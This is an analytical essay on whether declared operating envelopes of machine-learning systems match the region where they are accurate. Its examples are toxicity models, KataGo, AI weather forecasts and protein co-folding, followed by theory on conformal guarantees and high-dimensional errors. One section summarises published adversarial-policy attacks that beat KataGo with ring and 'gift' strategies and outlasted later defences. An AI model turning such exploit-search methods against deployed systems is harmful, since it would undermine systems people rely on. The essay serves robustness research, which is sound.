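In defense of envelopes, distance to the training data does predict error on average, even if chemical categories don't. *ToxLens* (2026) sorted test compounds into quarters by their similarity to the nearest training compound. Averaged over a range of toxicity tests, the AUC rose from 0.77 in the most distant quarter to 0.86 in the closest. *Understanding Conformation Importance in Data-Driven Property Prediction Models* reports that errors in six calculated properties also grew as similarity fell. In the comparison by Fooladi and colleagues, ranking the ways of splitting the data by the typical Tanimoto distance between test and training compounds gave almost the same order as ranking them by the drop in AUC, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. That distance can be computed without training a model.

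This is far better than the scaffold rule or the runway cone managed, but it describes groups of compounds. Even in the quarter that a strict envelope would reject, the AUC was 0.77, well above guessing. The trend also varied by test. Across the quarters, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 for one oestrogen receptor test but hardly changed for the Ames test, which detects compounds that cause mutations. *ToxLens* warns against treating similarity as a rule for single molecules. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026) likewise rates fingerprint distance as only modestly useful for finding a model's least reliable predictions.

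Distance from the training data made no clear difference to accuracy in a test on PFAS, a class of long-lasting fluorine compounds. *A Chemical Foundation Model Benchmark for PFAS Bioactivity Prediction* evaluated a model on 209 PFAS after removing each one's closest relatives from the training data. From the least to the most similar quarter of these compounds, the AUC was 0.737, 0.724, 0.730 and 0.759. The compounds were all moderately distant, with a typical similarity of about 0.45 to their nearest training compounds, so the test covers only that range.

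The flat scores don't show that the model would do equally well on the rest of the class. The benchmark also measured how similar 20,793 untested PFAS were to the training compounds. Only 46.9% had an average similarity of at least 0.3 to their five nearest training compounds, and only 12.2% reached 0.5. Most were further from the training data than any tested compound, so an envelope defined as "PFAS" would mainly cover compounds at distances where nobody has measured this model's accuracy.

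## Why do superhuman narrow systems fail inside precisely defined domains?

Loose wording could explain some of the gap between a model's declared envelope and the region where it works, since people can disagree about whether a compound is "similar" or a road is "wet". That explanation doesn't apply to the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and a short program can check whether any move is legal. The declared envelope is every position that legal play can reach. There are roughly 10^172 possible positions, too many to test, but the rules determine exactly which ones are in the envelope.

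KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

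Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting how the game ends. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer scoring rules it had trained on. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

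Repeating the training against the patched program produced a more serious attack. The new adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

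The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Its strategy also works against other programs, at least when a human plays it. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

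Whether KataGo works on legal Go positions therefore depends on how often each kind of position turns up. Against ordinary opponents, its error rate inside the envelope is tiny. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. But an opponent who knows about rings of stones can produce one in nearly every game, and KataGo then loses most of those games.

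### Defences that held only against old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. A version from May 2023 won all 50 games against the old adversary at 32 visits, but after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One was a nine-round arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The table gives the main results from both papers. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so win rates at different numbers of visits are not directly comparable.

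| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, some ring training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more ring training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more ring training | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, still more ring training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
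| After nine rounds | Final adversary from the arms race (ring) | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary (ring) | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack took only 6% as much computing as KataGo's training, and the new adversary in the last row took less than 5%.

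In the arms race, each version of KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, but new variants of the ring still beat it. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, and Tseng and colleagues report that people find all of them about equally easy to defend against.

The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat this architecture too, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may develop habits that its games never test. They haven't shown this directly, and it can't be the whole explanation. A lack of ring positions in training could explain the original weakness, but KataGo later trained on many of them and still misjudged slightly different ones.

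### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The envelope of a global weather model is also easy to state, since it covers the whole planet on any day. Learned weather models take the state of the atmosphere on a grid, predict its state some hours later, and then use that prediction as the next input. Their envelope includes gray swans, events that are physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains none.

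Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of a weather model, FourCastNet. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). The pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so this roughly removes storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale. The control version lost the same amount of data, a quarter of the total, but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, then tested all of them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 strength in ERA5, with pressure below 970 hPa.

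The control did about as well as a model trained on everything. The version trained without strong storms predicted their tracks about as well but badly underestimated their strength. When its forecasts began before a storm became strong, the predicted pressure fell for about a day and then levelled off near 980 hPa. When they began with a storm already stronger than any in training, the model predicted that it would weaken. None of its forecasts realistically reached the lowest pressures observed. Its scores on ordinary global weather were nearly the same as the other versions', so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

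Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for one ocean at a time. Models trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific, or from the North Atlantic, still forecast that every Category 5 storm in that ocean would intensify, and many forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. The Western Pacific version matched the fully trained model on only 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, so the transfer from other oceans was partial.

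These results show that "no tropical cyclone below 988 hPa" would fit the model trained without strong storms better than a limit on pressure alone or a limit by ocean. A limit on pressure alone would fail because the training data still contained winter storms from outside the tropics, which often have pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms didn't help the model, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. A limit by ocean would be too strict, since the model can learn from similar storms in other oceans. However, the experiment covers only one early model, and the gap between the strongest storms in its training data and those in the test is larger than a forecaster would usually face.

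### Records, averages and smoothing

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the cyclone experiment, examined a real storm that brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai in April 2024. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Many storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

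To test whether the models had learned from those storms, the researchers retrained GraphCast with the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai capped at 30 mm. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressure stayed accurate. This is good evidence that GraphCast shares what it learns across regions, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate, because the capped data trained it to forecast no more than about 30 mm for such storms. Deleting the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a cleaner test but taken far more computing.

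GraphCast also underestimated events well within its training range. On five storms with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. The Dubai study attributes part of this to smoothing, because neural networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail and heavy rain is very local.

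Smoothing also complicates comparisons between learned models and physics-based ones. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) disputes a finding by Zhang and colleagues that learned models systematically underestimate record-breaking weather. The models in that comparison each gave a single forecast and were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that each day has a 90% chance of 36 °C and a 10% chance of 42 °C. The ideal average forecast is 36.6 °C, yet it is 5.4 °C too low on every day that reaches 42 °C.

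Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts representing the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on land temperatures and winds in 2022. The learned ensembles were better for record heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin over the old record, and their advantage for heat grew with the margin. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger margins and longer lead times.

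Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For two learned ensembles, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so the learned models had no advantage over a corrected physics model on this measure, although they did better on scores for probability and intensity.

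These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. Both studies define records separately for each place and month, and a record for London in July would be an ordinary day in many other places. The studies show that learned models can forecast weather that is new to a location, which fits the Dubai result. They don't test events stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

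Learned weather models remain weak at predicting cyclone intensity, even for storms like those in their training data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that the best learned ensemble located storms more accurately than the physics-based ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, it underestimated their peak winds, while the ECMWF ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5, the dataset on which these models first trained, also understates the strongest winds. Better data may fix much of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a model also trained on a dedicated cyclone database forecast intensity better than specialised regional models. Where no suitable storm exists, researchers could simulate one. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions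 of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model produced a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data, though the storms are only as realistic as the model that produced them.

### Drug molecules in pockets that can't hold them

Co-folding models predict how a drug binds to a protein by predicting the protein's shape and the position of the small molecule, or ligand, together. The input is simple, consisting of the protein's sequence, written in an alphabet of 20 amino acids, and the ligand's structure. The best-known model, AlphaFold 3, placed about 81% of ligands correctly on a standard test in which the model has to find the binding site itself, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

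*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models by damaging the binding site. The study began with CDK2, a human protein that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and tried three ways of replacing every amino acid that touches the ATP. "Removal" used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which strips out most of the contacts. "Packing" used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. "Inversion" replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

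After removal, all four models put ATP in essentially the same place. After packing, some shifted it, but two left it entirely within the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. After inversion, the models again kept ATP in the original site. CDK2 with ATP was in their training data, but three of the four gave much the same result for the protein MEK1 and an inhibitor that binds where ATP normally would, a pair that was not in the training data.

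Not all of these answers should count as errors. Masters and colleagues simulated the physics of the altered CDK2 to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Binding site of CDK2 | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| Removal | 0.42 |
| Packing | 0.00 |
| Inversion | 0.00 |

Removal weakens binding without preventing it, so leaving ATP in the pocket may be a reasonable prediction in that test. Packing and inversion are the clear failures. A similar problem affects a test in which Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar one at a time. One model, Chai-1, moved the sugar out of its pocket after the first addition, which they count as the expected response. But their own simulation gives a 0.81 probability that the sugar is still bound with one methyl group. With two, the probability falls to 0.06.

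They then applied the three changes to 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on all of them. For each change, it kept the original position for more than half of the pairs it had previously got right. Its confidence score, which runs to 100, did little to identify these cases. Among pairs with a score above 80, it put the ligand in the original position for 78% of the unaltered proteins and for 42% to 52% of the altered ones. A chemist who relied only on high-confidence predictions would therefore still accept many that place the ligand in a ruined pocket. However, Masters and colleagues didn't simulate all 285 pairs, so some of those ligands may really bind.

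A co-folding model also has to place the ligand somewhere. It can indicate that a ligand doesn't bind only through a low confidence score, so an unreliable score is a more serious fault than the placement itself.

The likely cause is that most of these models look up related sequences and structures in a database before predicting. When a dozen amino acids in a long sequence change, the search usually returns the same relatives, so much of the model's input stays the same and so does its prediction. This works well for natural proteins, whose relatives usually bind similar molecules in similar ways, but it fails when someone alters the binding site. Real drug resistance often involves only one or two changes in a binding site, and an experiment that changes every contact at once provides little evidence about those cases.

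### Which conditions would have helped

| Failure | Likely cause | Condition that would exclude it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo loses a ring of stones | Self-play doesn't explore such positions | No large rings | Nobody thought of it before the attack, and an opponent can force one |
| Storm model underestimates Category 5 cyclones | No strong cyclones in training | No tropical cyclone below 988 hPa | It excludes the storms that matter most |
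| GraphCast underestimates the heaviest rain | Smoothing | No more than about 60 mm in 12 hours | The forecast itself stays below the limit |
| Co-folding model keeps a ligand in a ruined pocket | Remembered patterns | Natural binding sites only | It also rejects altered sites that still bind |
| Co-folding model keeps an altered ligand in place | Remembered patterns | Only ligands known to bind | Finding new ones is the purpose of the model |

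A list would have helped most with the cyclones, because the makers of a weather model can look up the strongest storm of each type in their data before releasing it. A monitor could also have warned forecasters, since the pressure forecast by the model trained without strong storms typically fell below 988 hPa before levelling off. Forecasters could then have turned to a physics-based forecast, though the warning would not have shown how strong the storm would become.

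The monitor would not trigger for heavy rain, because GraphCast's output never reaches the range where the model is unreliable. The same problem arose for molecules with rare property values.

For proteins, the useful condition is easy to write and to check against a database of natural sequences, but it would catch only the altered pockets, not the altered ligands. In another test on the unaltered CDK2, Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. The models mostly left the molecule in place, and the predictions had no overlapping atoms that a simple check could detect. The researchers also looked at protein family, the number of training examples, pocket size and several features of the ligand, but none of these clearly separated the proteins on which AlphaFold 3 failed from the rest of the 285.

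Go has the most exact envelope, but it is the hardest case for a list of known failures. Once people knew about the ring, they could describe it in a sentence and teach a novice to defend against it. A program could check the board for rings too, but it would only warn KataGo's operator that the next move may be bad. The warning wouldn't supply a better move, and a player can't decline a position in the middle of a game. The rule against early passing worked because it named the exact action to avoid.

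## Could any list of conditions match the competence region exactly?

An envelope made of attribute values can only accept or reject whole cells, where a cell is the set of inputs that share the same values. If a model is right on some inputs in a cell and wrong on others, the envelope must either include inputs the model gets wrong or exclude inputs it gets right. Adding conditions to the list therefore doesn't guarantee an exact match, even though chest drains, software upgrades and KataGo's rings were all easy to name once someone had found them.

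### The smallest possible disagreement

Let p be the model's accuracy in a cell. An envelope that includes the cell lets through the model's errors there, which make up a share 1 − p of the cell's inputs. An envelope that excludes it gives up the correct answers, a share p. Even the better choice costs the smaller of the two, min(p, 1 − p). If w is each cell's share of all inputs, no selection of cells can beat this floor:

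Missed errors + availability cost ≥ sum over all cells of w × min(p, 1 − p)

Suppose that a road detector meets only three kinds of conditions.

| Cell | Share of inputs | Accuracy | Disagreement if included | Disagreement if excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry roads by day | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.594 |
| Wet roads by day | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0.285 |
| Wet roads at night | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

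The best envelope includes the two daytime cells and drops the third. It disagrees with the model scope on 6.1% of inputs (0.006 + 0.015 + 0.040 = 0.061), and any other envelope built from these cells disagrees on more. Inside the best envelope, the detector is right 97.7% of the time.

This sum counts a missed error and a lost correct answer as equally bad. If a missed error is k times as bad, a cell is worth including only when p is above k/(k + 1). With k = 30, the threshold is 96.8%, so wet roads by day drop out too. The envelope then accepts 60% of inputs, and the model is 99% accurate on them.

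Adding an attribute splits cells into smaller ones. This never raises the floor, and lowers it only if the split isolates inputs on which the model is wrong more often than right. Splitting a cell with 95% accuracy into halves with accuracies of 99% and 91% leaves its floor at 5%. But if one twentieth of the cell has an accuracy of 20% and the rest 98.9%, separating them lowers the floor to about 2%.

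The runway detector's landing cone fails this test, because the detector was right on more than three quarters of the images on each side of the cone's boundary. Enforcing the cone therefore matches the detector's model scope less closely than accepting every image does. Accepting every image disagrees with the scope on 20.2% of images. Enforcing the cone disagrees on 31.5%, because it accepts errors on 15.6% of images and rejects correct answers on 15.9%.

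The floor reaches zero only when the model is always right or always wrong within each cell. Giving every possible input its own cell would guarantee that, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. Whoever writes the list would need to know the right answer for each one.

### A hidden factor inside one cell

A cell's accuracy also depends on things that its description leaves out. Suppose that a detector in the cell "clear, daytime, motorway" is right 99% of the time when some hidden factor is absent and 40% of the time when it is present. If a share q of the inputs have the factor, then

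accuracy in the cell = 0.99 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q

Accuracy is 96.1% when q is 5% and 81.3% when q is 30%. Only the mix has changed, as with the detector in two towns. A tester who allows 5% errors would approve the cell at the first mix, but the detector would exceed that limit once the factor reached 6.8% of inputs.

Finding and naming the factor helps, but the conditions still don't match the competence region exactly. When the factor is present in 30% of the cell's inputs, excluding those inputs cuts the errors that get through from 18.7% of the cell's inputs to 0.7%. It also discards correct answers on 12% of the cell's inputs, because the detector is still right 40% of the time when the factor is present.

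### How many cells a tester can afford

Every new attribute multiplies the number of cells. Twelve attributes with three levels each, which is modest for a road envelope, make 3^12 = 531,441 cells.

The number of trials needed for each cell follows from a standard bound for held-out tests, which *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) restates. If the model fails on a share r of a cell's inputs, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1/1,000, that chance drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so a tester needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total.

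Across all the cells, this comes to 1.6 billion trials without one failure. But the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, so if every cell's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, about 26,600 cells would still pass by luck. Having 95% confidence in all the cells at once requires about 16,000 trials per cell, or 8.6 billion in total.

Testers need far fewer trials if they cover combinations of two attributes instead. Each trial tests one combination from every pair of attributes, and each pair has only nine combinations, so 27,000 evenly spread trials can test each combination 3,000 times. But the result for "rain and night" is an average over the other ten attributes, and a hidden factor can distort it as just described. A failure that requires ten particular levels at once would appear in only about one in 59,000 evenly spread trials.

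### Why no one can guarantee accuracy on every single input

A user would like a guarantee for the input at hand rather than an average over a cell. Conformal prediction, the best-developed tool for attaching guarantees to predictions, works with any model and replaces its single answer with a set of answers.

Suppose an engineer has a model that predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. She runs it on 99 further patients whose results she knows and ranks its errors by size. She then gives each new patient a range, the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the range contains the true result at least 95% of the time. This holds for any model, as long as the new patients come from the same source as the 99.

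That 95% is an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that the range could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right often enough for older ones. The guarantee that a patient would want is

Probability that Y is in C(x), given that X = x, is at least 1 − α

for almost every x, where X is the patient's data, Y the true result, C(x) the range and α the allowed error rate. It should also hold whatever process generates the data, since nobody knows that process.

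No useful method can meet this requirement, because a finite sample can't rule out an exception at the input in question. Suppose the answers are unusual in a small region that contains one input in a million. A sample of 10,000 examples misses this region 99% of the time, and the method then gets the same data it would have gotten without the exception. If it has to be right in that region too, it must always allow for the unusual answer. The same argument applies around every input and for every possible answer.

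Vovk proves this, extending a lemma by Lei and Wasserman. When the answer is a number, the range must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. When the answer is a label, the set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 possible labels and α = 5%, the set contains at least 950 of them on average.

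The result applies to a model's scope if the label is whether the model is right. Consider a checker that outputs "right", "wrong" or "could be either", with a 95% guarantee for each input. By Vovk's theorem, its output must include "right" at least 95% of the time and "wrong" at least 95% of the time, so it must output "could be either" at least 90% of the time, even for an excellent model.

A similar limit applies to estimating a probability instead of giving a verdict when the outcome is partly down to chance. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied ranges for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at an input, without assumptions about the data. Although the ranges only had to be right on average over inputs, not at every one, they do not shrink to a point as the data grow. If a model had a 96% chance of being right on every input, Barber's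 formula gives an average width of at least 40 percentage points for a 95% range, for example from 60% to 100%, no matter how much data there is.

Assuming that accuracy changes smoothly from one input to the next can remove the obstacle, because nearby examples then provide evidence about the input at hand. Barber cites the standard rate for this approach, in which the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)) for n examples, d input dimensions and a basic level of smoothness. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about 5 × 10^30 times as much in 100. The smoothness assumption can also be false, as it is for molecules on activity cliffs.

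### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

A guarantee for groups falls between an average over everyone and a guarantee for each individual. Barber and colleagues first considered every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Guaranteeing 99.5% overall is an easy way to guarantee 95% for every such group, because even if all the failures fell in one tenth of the population, they would affect only 5% of that tenth. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially nothing does better. If errors follow a bell curve, this makes the ranges 43% wider than a 95% overall guarantee would, and the increase is larger for smaller groups or for data with more extreme errors.

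If the groups are specified beforehand, the engineer can rank the errors separately for each group and use that group's own margin. Vovk shows that the guarantee then holds within each group. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 held-out examples per group, because with fewer the range is infinite. That is far fewer than the 3,000 trials per cell needed for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the guarantee is weaker and applies to the range of answers, not the model's single answer.

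Ranking errors this way requires groups that don't overlap. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed that restriction, so one image can count towards "night", "rain" and "motorway" at once. For a finite list of groups, their method keeps the coverage of each group G within these limits:

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of inputs in G)

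With 20 groups, 10,000 held-out examples and a 90% target, coverage for a group that makes up 10% of inputs is between 90% and 92%. A randomised version reaches the target exactly.

Their method uses the fact that coverage is right at every input exactly when the coverage errors average to zero under every reweighting of the inputs. This can't be guaranteed for every reweighting, but it can be for a limited set. Weighting all inputs equally gives the ordinary average guarantee, and weighting only night images gives a guarantee for night images. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) therefore describes the impossibility result as "partially bypassed". *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups whose membership is uncertain, as when an image is only probably foggy.

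Gibbs and colleagues note that computer scientists have a related aim called multi-accuracy. A predictor is multi-accurate if its probabilities are right on average in every group on a list. Multicalibration also requires them to be right at each probability level within every group. If a detector's confidence scores are multicalibrated for night images, it is right on about 90% of the night images it scores at 0.9.

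Guarantees for named groups can also hold when the groups' shares change between the sample and actual use. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves one that applies as long as each group is common enough to appear in the sample. The jump from 5% to 30% in the earlier example would then be manageable, but only if the factor had a name and every input were labeled for it.

The set of groups can also be only so rich. Barber and colleagues measure its richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. One natural choice is to group all the inputs within some distance of a given input, which gives a VC dimension of d + 1 for inputs made of d numbers. They prove that, for a slightly stronger form of the guarantee, nothing beats the inefficient 99.5% solution when the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2 for n examples. An ImageNet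 photograph at a common size has 150,528 numbers, so 75,000 examples are too few to improve on that solution for every such neighbourhood of photographs. With two numbers, the VC dimension is 3, and a modest sample is enough.

### New inputs almost never lie between the training examples

People often picture a model's safe region as the space between its training examples. The convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, makes this idea exact. In two dimensions, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points.

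Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often test images fall inside this hull. They used a network trained on ImageNet that describes each photograph by 512 internal numbers, and picked a few of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of about a million training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull grows roughly as 2^(d/2)/d, or about 10^13 for 100 dimensions.

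A simple underlying structure in the data doesn't help. Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

Image models nonetheless do well on ordinary test sets, so whether an input lies outside the hull is a poor guide to whether the model gets it right, as Balestriero and colleagues also conclude. An envelope that accepted only inputs inside the hull would reject nearly everything a good image model can handle. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses the hull as a limit on where to trust a learned function, and warns that it may be too conservative in high dimensions. However, test images may not be far outside the hull, since *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extent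 of extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited".

Envelopes usually list a range for each attribute, which errs in the opposite direction. If the training data fill a circle, they fill 79% of the square formed by their ranges. With 12 attributes, the ball fills only 0.03% of the box. The rest consists of corners, where every attribute is within its range but no training example has that combination of values. How much this matters depends on how often inputs land in the corners. Some corners will never receive any inputs, but a list of ranges doesn't show which ones.

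### Errors close to most inputs

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with an exactly known answer. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

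A targeted search still found errors on the spheres themselves. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem that applies to any model on this task. If the accuracy on the inner sphere is p and there are n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

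Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

up to a constant factor, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million raises it only to about 0.23.

The theorem follows from the shape of high-dimensional spheres, where almost all the surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. The errors are furthest from other points, on average, when they form a single cap around a pole. Even then, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down to about 0.10 above the equator, so it is close to most points.

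A cell in an envelope can therefore be almost perfectly accurate and still have errors close to most of its inputs. No condition on brightness or road type could separate those errors from the inputs around them. Ordinary use would rarely encounter one, but someone searching for them could find them, as the adversary did with KataGo.

It is less clear how far this applies to real data. When Gilmer and colleagues used fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, though it could have missed some. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images and is 6.59 away from a typical image. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry therefore doesn't force errors to be so close in that dataset, and better training could move them farther away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text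 on the theory of deep learning, also says this geometry probably doesn't explain adversarial examples by itself.

### Where a match is feasible

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on the spheres. The boundary between its two answers can be written as a formula with 500 coefficients, and the network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, all the coefficients were within these limits, which proved that the model scope covered the whole task. With a million training examples, more than half the coefficients were outside the limits, although the network made no errors on 20 million test points.

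Such proofs are rarely available for large networks, but a model with few inputs can instead be tested on a dense grid. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, defined by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). A component for take-off covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. The developers have too little data from below sea level, so they limit the learned model to altitudes of 0 feet and above. A grid with steps of Mach 0.01 and 100 feet covers this region with 6,191 points, and a computer can run the model on all of them. With 100 values per input, five inputs would need 10^10 points and twelve would need 10^24.

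Kaakai and colleagues also give an example in which the aircraft flies at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3, well inside the envelope, but the model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225. This happens because the air is warmer than it was in the training data, and the envelope omits air temperature. They call such inputs "novelty" data and note that monitoring may not detect them, because if the relevant feature were known, it would already be in the envelope. The right answer at a given altitude and speed varies with temperature, so even infinitely small cells would leave the floor on disagreement above zero. A low-dimensional envelope can match the competence region only if the inputs determine the answer.

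Researchers can sometimes prove that a network follows a rule for every input in a stated region, as they did with networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a very large table. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, each with five inputs that describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. The table therefore defines the correct output for these networks. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks for every input in a continuous region. They proved, for example, that most of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The program also found inputs that broke some other rules.

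These proofs cover particular safety rules and don't establish that the networks agree with the table everywhere, that the table's advice is good, or that the sensors are accurate. Where a proof fails, engineers know which region is affected and could keep using the table there. Kaakai and colleagues report that practitioners are applying their own approach to airborne collision avoidance.

### Settling for a smaller envelope

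A safety engineer can reply that envelopes aren't meant to match the competence region exactly. An envelope is safe if the model is reliable everywhere inside it, even if the model also works in many places outside. Kaakai and colleagues allow for this when they write that developers may restrict a model's envelope "to limit the design to a feasible region".

This reply is right about testing. Ten well-chosen cells need about 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 1.6 billion. A very low overall error rate also limits the damage a hidden factor can do. Suppose tests show an error rate of at most 0.1% across the envelope, and 5% of the test inputs have the factor. The error rate on those inputs can be at most 0.1% / 5% = 2%, since a higher rate would push the overall rate above 0.1%. If the factor later rises to 30% of inputs, the overall error rate can reach at most 0.6%. In general, the overall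 rate can't grow by a factor larger than the largest ratio of an input type's new share to its old one.

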